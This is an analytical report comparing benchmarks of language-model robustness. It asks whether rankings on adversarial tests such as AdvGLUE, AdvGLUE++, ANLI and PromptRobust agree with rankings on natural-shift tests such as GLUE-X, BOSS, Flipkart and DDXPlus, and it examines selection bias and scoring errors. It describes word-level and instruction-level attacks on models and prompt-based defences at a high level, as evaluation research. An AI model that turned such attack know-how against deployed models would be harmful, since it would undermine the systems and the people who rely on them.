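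Yang and colleagues report that the link between clean and shifted scores varies in strength by task, and that the two are inversely correlated on the paraphrase task MRPC. Their published scores don't support the second claim, because the 19 models' ranks on clean and shifted MRPC correlate at 0.61, which is clearly positive, though weaker than the correlation for the overall averages.

### Two tests of the same kind often disagree too

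A low correlation between an adversarial test and a natural-shift test suggests a difference between the two kinds only if tests of the same kind agree better with each other, and often they don't.

Within AdvGLUE, the five word-level attacks rank the ten models similarly, even though they alter words in different ways. The rank correlation between any two of them is 0.90 to 0.96. Their correlations with the ANLI items are much weaker, at 0.32 to 0.46, with typos at 0.40. RoBERTa (trained with FreeLB) and ELECTRA cause most of the disagreement. They come first and joint second on the ANLI items but seventh and eighth on typos.

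Wang and colleagues say their results align with the public ANLI leaderboard, citing ALBERT's strong performance on both. Across all ten rows, the overall AdvGLUE average correlates with the ANLI items at 0.58, so the alignment is only partial. "Adversarial robustness" evidently covers at least two abilities here: coping with edited words and coping with sentences that people wrote to be difficult.

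Results also differ between tasks within each suite. Correlations between AdvGLUE's five tasks (ten pairs) range from 0.27 (SST-2 with MNLI) to 0.88 (SST-2 with QNLI) and average 0.49. Correlations between GLUE-X's eight tasks (28 pairs) range from 0.34 (MRPC with CoLA) to 0.89 (RTE with the sentence-similarity task STS-B) and average 0.69.

Adversarial and natural-shift robustness seem about equally coherent when the models are of similar size. On the five shared tasks, GLUE-X's average correlation is 0.74 for all 19 models. But GLUE-X covers a wider range of models than AdvGLUE, from 12 million to 774 million parameters, and a weak model tends to be weak at everything. For the seven large models, the average is 0.54, close to AdvGLUE's 0.49.

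To compare agreement within and between the suites fairly, the models should be the same throughout. For the four shared models and five shared tasks, the average correlations are:

| Pair of tests | Mean ρ |
|---|---|
| Two different tasks, both from GLUE-X | 0.58 |
| Two different tasks, both from AdvGLUE | 0.50 |
| Two different tasks, one from each suite | 0.36 |
| The same task in both suites | 0.60 |

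Model rankings agree somewhat less when both the task and the kind of test change. But when only the kind of test changes, for example from adversarial SST-2 to shifted SST-2, one ranking predicts the other about as well as the ranking on one natural-shift task predicts the ranking on another. With only four models, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The published scores don't show that the kind of test matters more than the task.

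### BOSS gives contradictory answers

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues published BOSS scores for six models that can be ranked together. Two are T5 models fine-tuned on the whole training set. The other four are prompted: T0-3B, LLaMA-7B, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo.

The first column of correlations uses scores for prompts that contain only instructions. In the second, the prompts for the three larger prompted models also include worked examples from the training source. The fine-tuned models and T0-3B have the same scores in both columns.

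| Pair of test sets | Instructions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI (adversarial) and ContractNLI (natural) | −0.43 | 0.83 |
| ANLI (adversarial) and WANLI (machine-written) | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| WANLI (machine-written) and ContractNLI (natural) | −0.66 | 0.14 |
| AdvQA (adversarial) and NewsQA (natural) | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| AdvQA (adversarial) and SearchQA (natural) | −0.37 | 0.03 |
| NewsQA (natural) and SearchQA (natural) | −0.71 | −0.60 |

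In question answering, the adversarial set AdvQA ranks the models in much the same order as NewsQA, but the two natural sets, NewsQA and SearchQA, rank them in nearly opposite orders. A researcher using only NewsQA would therefore report that the two kinds of robustness go together, while SearchQA alone would suggest no relation or a negative one. The correlation of 0.89 between AdvQA and NewsQA is high for six models, since random orders would reach it only about 2% of the time, but it is also the highest of six correlations in its column.

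The reversal between NewsQA and SearchQA comes from the two fine-tuned models, which take the top two places on NewsQA and the bottom two on SearchQA. Both learned the task from SQuAD's Wikipedia questions, whereas SearchQA pairs quiz questions with text from Google results. The correlation here mostly reflects the difference between fine-tuned and prompted models and is little evidence about robustness within either group.

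The results for natural language inference are even less stable. Adding examples to three models' prompts changes the correlation between ANLI and ContractNLI from −0.43 to 0.83. Nearly all of the change comes from ContractNLI, where LLaMA falls from the best score of the six models (68.18%) to the worst (19.30%). T0-3B with instructions only and T5-3B before any fine-tuning both score 46.29% on this set. Two different models are unlikely to match to the second decimal unless both give the same label to nearly every item. A ContractNLI score may therefore reflect which label a model gives most often, so neither correlation with ANLI is very reliable.

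### Later results have not closed the gap

Testing more models on both suites would help, but the public AdvGLUE leaderboard has only two entries newer than the original results, both from 2022. CreAT, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, scored 62.49, and an entry listed as "TBD-name", from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, scored 65.45. Neither appears in the GLUE-X paper, so the number of shared models remains four. ELECTRA's score is still 41.69, and nobody has submitted a second ELECTRA run to check whether the first was a fluke.

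Studies of natural shift alone have been much larger. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) covers more than 350 models, with SQuAD as the reference and 15 other question-answering datasets as the shifted tests. With that many models, one outlier like ELECTRA would hardly change a rank correlation.

Some natural-shift tests have also become too easy to separate newer models. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a shifted test set as solved if at least one model had over 90% clean accuracy and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted text. Fourteen pairings of a training set with a shifted test set met this standard.

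MNLI-trained models now handle GLUE-X's MNLI-mismatched and SNLI sets well. Gupta and colleagues note that GLUE-X leaves out DNLI, a set of dialogue sentences on which the same models still struggle. ANLI also remained hard. Among models with at least 85% clean accuracy, the best scores on its three rounds were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%, 26 to 43 points below those models' clean accuracy.

Because of this gap in difficulty, a low correlation among strong models could mean only that one of the two tests no longer separates them. Once the best models all score about as well on a shifted test as on clean text, their order on it depends on small differences that another training run might reverse, while their order on ANLI can still reflect large differences. Any new comparison therefore needs natural-shift sets, such as DNLI, that still separate strong models.

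Until January 2024, researchers had to submit a model to AdvGLUE's organisers to get a test score. The organisers have since released the test set with its labels and the attack used for each example, so anyone can now make the comparison by running the other 15 GLUE-X models on it. Those models are all older than the release, so they can't have seen the answers in training, though newer models might have.

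## Does choosing examples that fool certain models distort the ranking?

Choosing examples that fool certain models distorts the ranking, because the resulting test underestimates the robustness of those models and of any others that make similar mistakes. But this doesn't explain ELECTRA's low score on AdvGLUE. The examples there were chosen using BERT and RoBERTa models, so the selection should have helped ELECTRA.

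### A worked case

Suppose several models each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and a test keeps only the 200 items that model A gets wrong.

| Model | Share of A's errors it repeats | Score on all 1,000 | Score on the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All | 80% | 0% |
| Retrained copy of A | Four fifths | 80% | 20% |
| Model that shares half of A's errors | Half | 80% | 50% |
| Model with independent errors | One fifth | 80% | 80% |

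Filtering can rank a worse model above a better one. If a test has 1,000 items and the filtered version keeps only the 200 that model A gets wrong, another model's score is the share of those 200 it gets right. A model with 90% accuracy on the full test makes 100 errors, and if 90 of them are also A's, it scores only 55% on the filtered test. A model with 70% accuracy whose errors are independent of A's scores about 70%.

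The figure for the retrained copy is realistic. In *Beat the AI*, crowdworkers wrote questions that a particular model answered wrongly, so the original model scored zero by design. The researchers then retrained the same model ten times with different random seeds. Retrained copies of BERT answered 19.7% of the questions exactly right, compared with 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF, an older reading-comprehension model.

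Selection can also reverse a ranking, as Nie and colleagues' ANLI results suggest. The table shows accuracy for BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on SNLI and MNLI.

| Model | Clean MNLI | ANLI round 1 (BERT surrogate) | Round 2 (RoBERTa surrogates) | Round 3 (RoBERTa surrogates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

BERT's zero in round 1 is automatic because the examples were chosen to fool it, so rounds 2 and 3 are better evidence. The examples in those rounds were chosen to fool RoBERTa models trained on more data, so neither model in the table was the target. RoBERTa still scores lower than BERT there, although it beats BERT by 4 points on clean text. But all four scores are below the 33% expected from guessing, so BERT's lead doesn't mean it handles these examples well.

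### How far filtering moved the rankings of 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect with an algorithm called AFLite, which removes easy items from an existing dataset:

1. Fine-tune a surrogate on a small part of the training data and use it to turn every item into a vector.
2. Train many weak classifiers on random subsets of the training vectors.
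3. Remove the items that most of these classifiers get right, and repeat until a round removes very few.

They filtered the validation sets of MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Each of 18 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, served in turn as the surrogate. They then ranked all 18 models on every filtered set, using separately fine-tuned versions of each model.

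Ranked models that came from the same pretrained model as the surrogate fell several places, except for the weakest, which had no room to fall. None of these models rose.

Rankings also changed between surrogates when Phang and colleagues ignored these same-model cases, but much of that may be noise. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest surrogate, nearly all scored between 35% and 45%, and none scored higher. If 18 models were spread evenly over those 10 points, the gap between neighbours would be about 0.6 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5 points for each score on a 1,000-item test (own calculation). On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Noise can't easily explain the same-model result, because noise would have moved some models up.

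Phang and colleagues found another problem in MNLI and SNLI, where five people had labelled each item. The stronger the surrogate, the less these people had agreed about the items left after filtering. Some of these items may be truly difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

Faulty items make up a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have a wrong answer key, and good models are marked wrong on all of them. These items make up 2% of the full test, but 10% of the errors of a model with 80% accuracy and 40% of the errors of a model with 95% accuracy. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited the apparent errors of leading models on six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of the cases to mistakes in the benchmarks. A new test built from those failures without checking them would consist mostly of faulty items.

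### The case against adversarial filtering

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, because it rewards models for being different rather than better. A developer could rank higher by avoiding the pretraining data of the model used to select the examples, so that the new model makes different mistakes, which the test doesn't contain.

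They also warn that filtering removes items that test what the surrogate already does well. If the surrogate handles negation, few negation items survive, and a new model that can't handle negation sees its score barely drop. Natural-shift tests still contain such items, so two models could rank in opposite order on the two suites because the filtered one barely tests a basic skill.

Bowman and Dahl would rather make ordinary benchmarks larger, harder and better annotated. They also see a use for occasional adversarial competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in several systems. Such a competition avoids the problem in the worked case because each model is tested on examples meant to fool that model.

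### What the defenders' remedies fix

*Dynabench* (2021), which introduced a platform where people write examples to fool live models, acknowledges that the data may depend too heavily on the models used to collect it. Its remedies, which ANLI partly used, are to collect data over repeated rounds, have people try to fool several models, and have humans validate the examples.

Collecting examples over several rounds spreads the disadvantage across models only if the models used to select the examples come from different families. ANLI used RoBERTa in the last two of its three rounds. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa and XLNet, a model from another family, on the same data, including all of ANLI's training sets. RoBERTa did better on clean MNLI (91.0% to 89.6%) and on round 1, but XLNet did better on rounds 2 and 3 and on ANLI as a whole (55.1% to 53.7%). *Dynabench* recommends adding good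 static tests to the rounds, which would reduce the bias.

With several surrogates, the result depends on how the builder combines them. The worked case extends to a second surrogate, B, with the same accuracy as A but independent errors. If the test keeps the 360 items that fool at least one of them, a retrained copy of A scores 53%, against 80% for an unrelated model. If it keeps only the 40 items that fool both, the copy scores 20%, the same as with A alone (own calculation).

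Recent benchmarks use both rules. *AGORA* (2026), a test of office work with documents, drops a task only if all three models on a panel solve it. To check for bias, its developers gave 102 dropped tasks to two models from outside the panel. These models solved 92% and 95% of the dropped tasks, compared with 59% and 50% of the tasks that stayed in. The dropped tasks were easy for other models too, but the remaining tasks could still be harder for the panel models than for equally good outside models.

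*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses the stricter rule for its factual questions, keeping only those that five open-weight models all get wrong. Its developers chose open-weight models to keep the selection separate from the proprietary models they evaluate. This makes the comparison fair only if the proprietary models all resemble those five about equally.

Other benchmark builders only disclose the bias. For *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) discarded or revised science problems that OpenAI's internal models solved, and they say they expect the test to be biased against those models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad problems, with 77% to Gemini 3 Pro's 76%, but the test may understate its lead.

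Human validation removes mislabelled and ambiguous items, but the items that remain were still selected because they fooled A. No remedy covers models that don't exist yet. *Dynabench* calls this "a very valid criticism" and expresses the hope that a varied group of good surrogates will approximate future models.

### What selection does to AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE's automatically generated examples all fooled the BERT and RoBERTa models used as surrogates. Its ranking of ten models includes versions of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned again with different random seeds, plus four BERT or RoBERTa models with robustness training. The other four models come from different families, and three of them, DeBERTa, ALBERT and T5, rank highest.

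Choosing examples that fool certain models would produce this pattern. T5's rise from seventh place on clean text to third on AdvGLUE is one piece of evidence that the two kinds of robustness go together at equal clean accuracy. The pattern weakens that evidence, since T5 may have gained those places partly because nobody chose the examples to fool it.

However, the disadvantage seems smaller than in *Beat the AI*. RoBERTa averages 56% on the word-level attacks, so it repeats only about 44% of its surrogate's errors, compared with more than 80% for the retrained question-answering models. One possible reason is that these attacks search for small edits that are just enough to make the surrogate err, and a retrained copy may have a slightly different boundary between labels.

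Correcting for how AdvGLUE's examples were selected wouldn't make its ranking agree better with GLUE-X's. A correction would raise RoBERTa and BERT, which rank below ELECTRA and T5 on GLUE-X. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks, across the four models they share, would stay at 0.4 if the correction were small. It would fall to 0.2 if RoBERTa overtook T5, and to −0.4 if BERT also overtook ELECTRA (own calculation).

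### Why did ELECTRA do so badly?

ELECTRA averages 46% on the word-level attacks, 10 points below RoBERTa, so it repeats more of the RoBERTa surrogate's errors than a retrained RoBERTa does. Selecting examples that fool the surrogate should have the opposite effect, hurting RoBERTa more than ELECTRA. ELECTRA also trails RoBERTa on the distractions (33% versus 42%), which Wang and colleagues didn't filter for fooling surrogates.

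Another hypothesis is that ELECTRA relies on the same shortcuts as the surrogates, such as treating shared words as a sign of entailment. Wang and colleagues likewise interpret the result as evidence that AdvGLUE exposes weaknesses common to different architectures. But ELECTRA collapses only on MNLI and RTE, so the shortcuts would have to matter far more on those two tasks than on the other three.

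Results from elsewhere don't suggest that ELECTRA is generally fragile:

- In *Models in the Loop* (2021), ELECTRA did considerably better than RoBERTa on questions with a distracting sentence added to the passage, even though both had trained only on ordinary SQuAD data. AdvGLUE's 57 AdvSQuAD items, which come from the same source, also favour ELECTRA, by 53% to 35%.
- *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten models before and after fine-tuning, using six attacks. The eight BERT-based models became less robust and the two ELECTRA-based ones became more robust. This says how fine-tuning changed each model, though, and not which was more robust in the end.
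- Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, report AdvGLUE scores for DeBERTa-v3-large, which shares ELECTRA's pretraining task of spotting words that another model has swapped in. With ordinary fine-tuning it scored 64.2% on MNLI and 79.0% on RTE.

The DeBERTa result makes it unlikely that the pretraining task alone caused the collapse. But DeBERTa-v3 differs from ELECTRA in other ways, and Zhao and Mao used AdvGLUE's small development set because the test set wasn't public yet.

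The remaining possible explanation for ELECTRA's 23.0% on RTE is an evaluation error. Models output label numbers, and if the scoring code assigns those numbers to the wrong labels, a good model will score below chance. RTE has only two labels, so reversing them would turn ELECTRA's score into 77.0%, second only to DeBERTa. That change alone would raise ELECTRA's AdvGLUE average from 41.7 to 52.5, ahead of RoBERTa, and the correlation with GLUE-X from 0.4 to 0.8 (own calculation).

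The MNLI scores also fit a label mix-up. A mix-up hurts most on items the model gets right, so scores should be lowest on the easier items. ELECTRA scores lower on the rest of the MNLI test than on the difficult ANLI and StressTest items, while the other nine rows all show the opposite (own calculation). But ELECTRA's clean scores on both tasks are normal, so the mistake would have to affect only the adversarial run. Nobody has reported such a mistake, and a real weakness to the automatic attacks could produce the same scores.

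An independent rerun of ELECTRA on AdvGLUE would help decide between these explanations. It would be easy now that the test labels are public, but none appears to have been published. If a newly fine-tuned ELECTRA scored near 77% on RTE, the original result would almost certainly be an error, and most of the apparent conflict between AdvGLUE and GLUE-X would disappear. If it scored near 23% again with the labels checked, ELECTRA would be a real example of a model that performs well on data from new sources but badly on adversarial edits.

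## Do large language models that do well on one kind also do well on the other?

Large language models that do well on adversarial text usually also do well on shifted text, but the agreement depends on the adversarial test. In published scores from 2023 to 2026, AdvGLUE and its successor rank models much as shift tests do, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.88 (calculated for this report, as are all correlations below except those reported by a study). ANLI ranks models almost independently of both. The agreement is also weaker among strong models, partly because their scores on the shift tests are so close.

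### What counts as shifted for a prompted model?

Because developers rarely disclose a prompted model's pretraining data, researchers can't be sure that any text is new to it. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that pretraining data cover a vast range of situations, so a model may have seen the items in general robustness tests, a problem called data leakage. Wang and colleagues ruled out GLUE-X for their study of ChatGPT because the model's training data may include all of GLUE.

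Researchers have tried three substitutes for a known shift:

- Recent data. Wang and colleagues relied on Flipkart and DDXPlus being newer than ChatGPT's training data, and called them "out-of-example" datasets.
- Unusual style. DecodingTrust, a 2023 evaluation of GPT models, rewrote film reviews in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry and tweets. The new sentences differ from the originals, but probably not from everything in pretraining, since any large web collection contains plenty of Shakespeare.
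- Assumption. Yang and colleagues, who compared two Llama models with Mixtral in 2024, simply assumed that Flipkart and DDXPlus were out-of-distribution for all three.

The third approach can become circular. When Mixtral did better than the Llama models on Flipkart reviews, Yang and colleagues suggested that the text may be less out-of-distribution for Mixtral. That may be true, but if we treat good scores as evidence that the text wasn't shifted, we can't use them to show that a model handles shifted text well.

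For prompted models, "natural-shift robustness" usually means accuracy on recent or unusual text. A correlation between this accuracy and adversarial accuracy is still informative, but it can't show how well a model performs on text that its training data lacked.

### Ten models in early 2023

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on adversarial and naturally shifted text without fine-tuning them for the tests or giving them worked examples. The adversarial tests were AdvGLUE's 576 development items and the 1,200 test items from ANLI's third round. The shifted tests were 331 Flipkart reviews and 100 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records. For DDXPlus, they translated each record from French, turned it into a doctor-patient dialogue, and asked the model to pick the most likely of about 50 diseases.

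The first two columns below are accuracies and the last two are F1 scores, all in percent.

| Model | AdvGLUE | ANLI | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.1 | 44.7 | 60.6 | 20.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.0 | 31.2 | 57.5 | 18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 56.5 | 37.1 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| Flan-T5-L | 49.0 | 31.4 | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.9 | 30.0 | 39.4 | 12.3 |
| OPT-66B | 45.5 | 41.7 | 44.5 | 0.3 |
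| DeBERTa-L | 44.4 | 30.7 | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| BART-L | 42.7 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-J-6B | 42.4 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 2.4 |
| BLOOM | 42.4 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| Random guessing | 46.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 4.0 |

Wang and colleagues published the adversarial results as attack success rates, but they seem to be ordinary error rates. Nearly all the AdvGLUE figures correspond to a whole number of examples out of the full test set, and ANLI has no unedited originals to calculate a success rate from. Subtracting each figure from 100 therefore gives accuracy.

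The last column excludes DeBERTa and BART. Both are much smaller than the other models, and the researchers used versions already fine-tuned on natural language inference.

| Pair of tests | All ten models | Eight prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE and DDXPlus | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| AdvGLUE and Flipkart | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| ANLI and DDXPlus | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| ANLI and Flipkart | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| AdvGLUE and ANLI (both adversarial) | 0.07 | 0.13 |
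| Flipkart and DDXPlus (both shifted) | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Among the prompted models, the AdvGLUE ranking matches the ranking on each of the two shifted tests more closely than those two rankings match each other. The weaker agreement between AdvGLUE and Flipkart comes mostly from the two small fine-tuned models. DeBERTa ties with ChatGPT for first place on Flipkart but scores below chance on AdvGLUE. As with BOSS, pooling fine-tuned and prompted models hides agreement within one group.

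The high correlations mostly reflect a gap between a few capable models and the rest. Only four of the ten models beat random guessing on AdvGLUE, so the order of the other six means little. OpenAI's three models rank in the top three on both AdvGLUE and DDXPlus, but their DDXPlus scores are within 1.3 points of each other, far too close to rank the models using only 100 patients.

GPT-J and BLOOM have identical scores on seven of the eight published tests, counting AdvGLUE as five, although BLOOM has about 30 times as many parameters. Either both models gave the same answer to nearly every question, or someone copied a row by mistake. Dropping BLOOM changes the correlations among the prompted models only a little. AdvGLUE then correlates at 0.89 with DDXPlus and 0.86 with Flipkart.

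ANLI scores correlate no more strongly with scores on the other adversarial test than with scores on the shifted tests. On ANLI, seven of the ten models score within four points of the 33.3% expected from guessing, so much of their ranking is probably noise. The low correlations with ANLI are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are separate. They do show that a claim about "adversarial robustness" in these models depends heavily on the choice of test.

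### Two defences that rarely helped both kinds

Yang and colleagues used the same two shifted datasets a year later, in what is one of the few studies designed to measure this correlation. For adversarial text, they used PromptRobust, which attacks the instruction, and AdvGLUE++, an extension of AdvGLUE that came out with DecodingTrust. They ran Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and Mixtral-8x7b without help and with two defences that change only the prompts:

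- The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) targets adversarial text. The model inspects the input for suspicious words, rewrites it, and judges whether the rewrite is good enough or needs another round. It then answers and checks its own answer.
- In-context rewriting (ICR) targets shifted text. The model sees examples of ordinary text and rewrites the input to resemble them before answering. For the adversarial tests, the researchers also showed it examples of typical edits.

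The table gives the change in accuracy from each defence, in points, averaged over the two tests of each kind (own calculation).

| Model and defence | Adversarial tests | Shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b with AHP | −4.0 | +2.8 |
| Llama2-7b with ICR | +3.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama2-13b with AHP | −13.2 | +1.7 |
| Llama2-13b with ICR | +1.2 | −2.8 |
| Mixtral with AHP | +2.1 | +5.3 |
| Mixtral with ICR | −2.6 | +4.2 |

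Five of the six combinations raised one kind of accuracy and lowered the other. In both Llama models, each defence had the opposite of its intended effect. AHP raised accuracy on shifted text and lowered it on adversarial text, while ICR did the reverse.

This table corrects the accuracy for Llama2-7b with ICR on DDXPlus from 0.600 to 0.160. The published 0.600 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.160, because the recall for that entry is 0.160 and accuracy equals recall in all 11 other entries for that dataset. An accuracy of 0.600 would also be more than four times the model's unaided score. It would make the change on shifted tests +21.0 instead of −1.0, which would look like the largest benefit in the study.

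Of the two defences tested on three models, only AHP on Mixtral improved both kinds of accuracy, and that result depends on a single attack. When this attack reworded the instruction while keeping its meaning, Mixtral scored 48.8% without a defence, about chance, and 86.0% with AHP. On PromptRobust's other four attacks, AHP lowered Mixtral's average from 88.0% to 85.4%.

Many of these changes are too small to interpret. The DDXPlus test has 100 patients, so at an accuracy of 20% the standard error is 4 points. The defences also required the models to answer in a fixed format such as JSON, and Yang and colleagues suspect this distracted the models from the task. They also noticed that rewriting often made sentences more neutral or positive, which harms sentiment classification.

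### Why the study reported three different correlations

Yang and colleagues fitted slopes within each model, so the neutral, negative and positive relations they reported are not correlations across models. They first rescaled each model's scores on each test so that the worst strategy scored 0 and the best scored 1, and paired each adversarial test with each shifted test.

Rescaling makes trivial differences look as large as important ones. AHP lowered Llama2-13b's accuracy on PromptRobust by 19 points from its unaided score. On DDXPlus, the model's three scores were 21.0%, 19.5% and 16.0%. After rescaling, both sets of scores run from 0 to 1, although the DDXPlus scores span only five points.

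The published accuracies for the three strategies common to all four tests give approximate slopes of 0.01 for Llama2-7b, −0.61 for Llama2-13b and 0.08 for Mixtral (own calculation). Only the negative slope is far from zero, mainly because of AHP, which hurt Llama2-13b on both adversarial tests. The "positive" relation for Mixtral barely differs from the "neutral" one for Llama2-7b. Yang and colleagues speculated that Mixtral's size or architecture might let it balance both kinds of robustness, but a slope of 0.08 from three strategies is little evidence for that.

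The unaided scores and the slope lead to opposite conclusions about Llama2-13b. Without aid, it scores higher than Llama2-7b on all four tests, by 5.9 to 6.7 points on the adversarial ones and 4.4 to 7.0 points on the shifted ones.

### Adversarial edits and Shakespearean film reviews

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) published scores for 16 newer models on both kinds of test, as part of a wider set of safety and security evaluations. The adversarial score averages results on AdvGLUE's 576 development items and AdvGLUE++'s 38,054 items. DecodingTrust's researchers made AdvGLUE++ by running five word-level attacks against Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, three chatbots built on Meta's first LLaMA models. AdvGLUE++ therefore tests newer models with attacks developed on more modern surrogates than BERT and RoBERTa.

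The shift score comes from DecodingTrust's film reviews, which were restyled in ten ways. Two versions change individual words, one by adding typos and extra spaces and the other by swapping in Shakespearean vocabulary ("do" becomes "doth"). For the other eight, a paraphrasing model rewrote whole sentences in four styles, twice per style, once choosing the most probable words and once sampling less probable ones.

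This is a poor stand-in for natural shift. A program generated the sentences, and one version uses typos, which are also a common adversarial attack. The reviews come from SST-2's development set, which AdvGLUE's creators also used as raw material for their sentiment attacks. If some of those reviews are hard for a model to classify, its scores could therefore drop on both tests.

The shift test also covers only sentiment, which makes up a fifth of the adversarial score. The last column of the next table therefore uses only the sentiment parts of AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++.

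| Models | Full adversarial score and shift score | Sentiment only |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| The ten above 86% on the shift test | −0.03 | 0.44 |

Across all 16 models, those with higher shift scores clearly tend to have higher adversarial scores. Among the ten best on the shift test, the correlation is close to zero (−0.03), but their shift scores range only from 86.2% to 89.5%, while their adversarial scores range from 38.9% to 67.2%. With only ten models, the 95% interval for that correlation is also very wide, from about −0.65 to 0.61.

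Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. IDA-Llama3.1-8B, a Llama model further trained with iterated distillation and amplification, has the best shift score of all 16 models but ranks tenth on the adversarial tests. Its worst results are on RTE, where it scores 9.9% on AdvGLUE and 7.9% on AdvGLUE++, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels. On adversarial sentiment it ranks sixth. It is therefore a weaker example of good shift robustness with poor adversarial robustness than its overall scores suggest.

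AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ agree much better with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.88 among the same ten models. This could mean the models really differ in adversarial robustness in a way the shift test misses. But the two adversarial suites share tasks and attack methods, which explains some of the agreement.

### Unreadable answers can create a correlation

Some of the lowest scores probably reflect a scoring program's failure to read the answers. R1-Qwen2.5-14B, a small model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored zero on AdvGLUE's 81 RTE items and 148 sentiment items. Random guessing between two labels would get about half right. The instructions called for exactly one word, but models of this type tend to write out long reasoning first.

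The same model scored 30.5% on the shift test, and the 7-billion-parameter model in its family scored 14.1%. Nobody selected the test sentences to fool either model, so sensitivity to style alone seems unlikely to explain scores so far below 50% on a two-way choice. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, attribute such results to brittleness caused by how these models learned from their teacher model. Brittleness may contribute, but it should make answers unstable rather than consistently wrong.

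The shift scores may not cover the same sentences for every model. All ten of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores are multiples of 1/872, which fits the 872 reviews in SST-2's development set. All ten scores for the 7-billion-parameter R1 model are multiples of 1/91 (own calculation), so the scoring program may have dropped most of that model's answers.

A formatting failure lowers a model's scores on both tests, which strengthens the correlation between them. An unreadable answer is a real failure for a user, but a correlation produced this way doesn't show whether models that resist attacks better are also more accurate on new styles.

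### The same comparison with 121 models

Deniz and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.75 between adversarial and shift scores across the 121 models in the 2026 edition of aiXamine, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.83. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and extreme scores can strongly affect it. They interpret the result as a sign that improvements in core capabilities bring gains in related areas.

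The paper prints both scores for 42 of the models, which is enough to see how much the extremes matter.

| Models | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Without three at or below 50% on the shift test | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Top 20 by overall aiXamine score | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Highest-ranked model from each of eight developers | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Including three of the 42 models raises Pearson's correlation from 0.47 to 0.86. Two are R1-distilled models, with shift scores of 30.5% and 10.0%, and the third is Llama3.2-1B, at 49.2%. The rank correlation changes much less. The correlation across the full set of 121 models may be less sensitive to outliers, but the reported value of 0.75 probably still overstates the correlation among models that can do the task.

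The correlation of 0.52 for the top 20 is better evidence than the near-zero result from 2025, because it is based on twice as many models with a wider range of shift scores. It is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, and the models aren't independent, since five of the 20 belong to the Qwen3.5 family.

The paper's seven Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 122 billion parameters, rank in the same order on both tests except for one swapped pair of neighbours (ρ = 0.96). The two rankings agree less across developers. Claude 4.5 ranks last of the top 20 on adversarial text but ninth on shifted text, while Qwen3.5-35B ranks ninth on adversarial text and 17th on shifted text. Taking only one model per developer still gives a correlation of 0.69, so the overall agreement doesn't come only from comparing large and small versions of the same model.

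In the table, "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. The team last tested these small, cheap versions in November and December 2025, so the results don't cover the leading models of that time or of late 2026.

Some scores are also less reliable than they look. Llama3.1-8B scored 87.6% on the shift test in the 2025 edition and 79.4% in 2026, a drop of 8 points that is almost as large as the range among the top 20 (82.4% to 91.6%). The scores for "DeepSeek-R1" in 2026 match those for "Deepseek Chat" in 2025 on both kinds of test, so one of the labels is probably wrong. Random errors like these usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation among strong models may be higher than 0.52.

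### Do the old tests still separate models?

AdvGLUE was still far from solved in 2025. ChatGPT averaged 70.1% on its 576 development items in February 2023. Two years later, Deniz and colleagues measured 71.1% for GPT-4o and 76.8% for DeepSeek Chat on the same items. Newer models may have seen these items in training, since they have been public for years, but the low scores suggest that few models memorised the answers.

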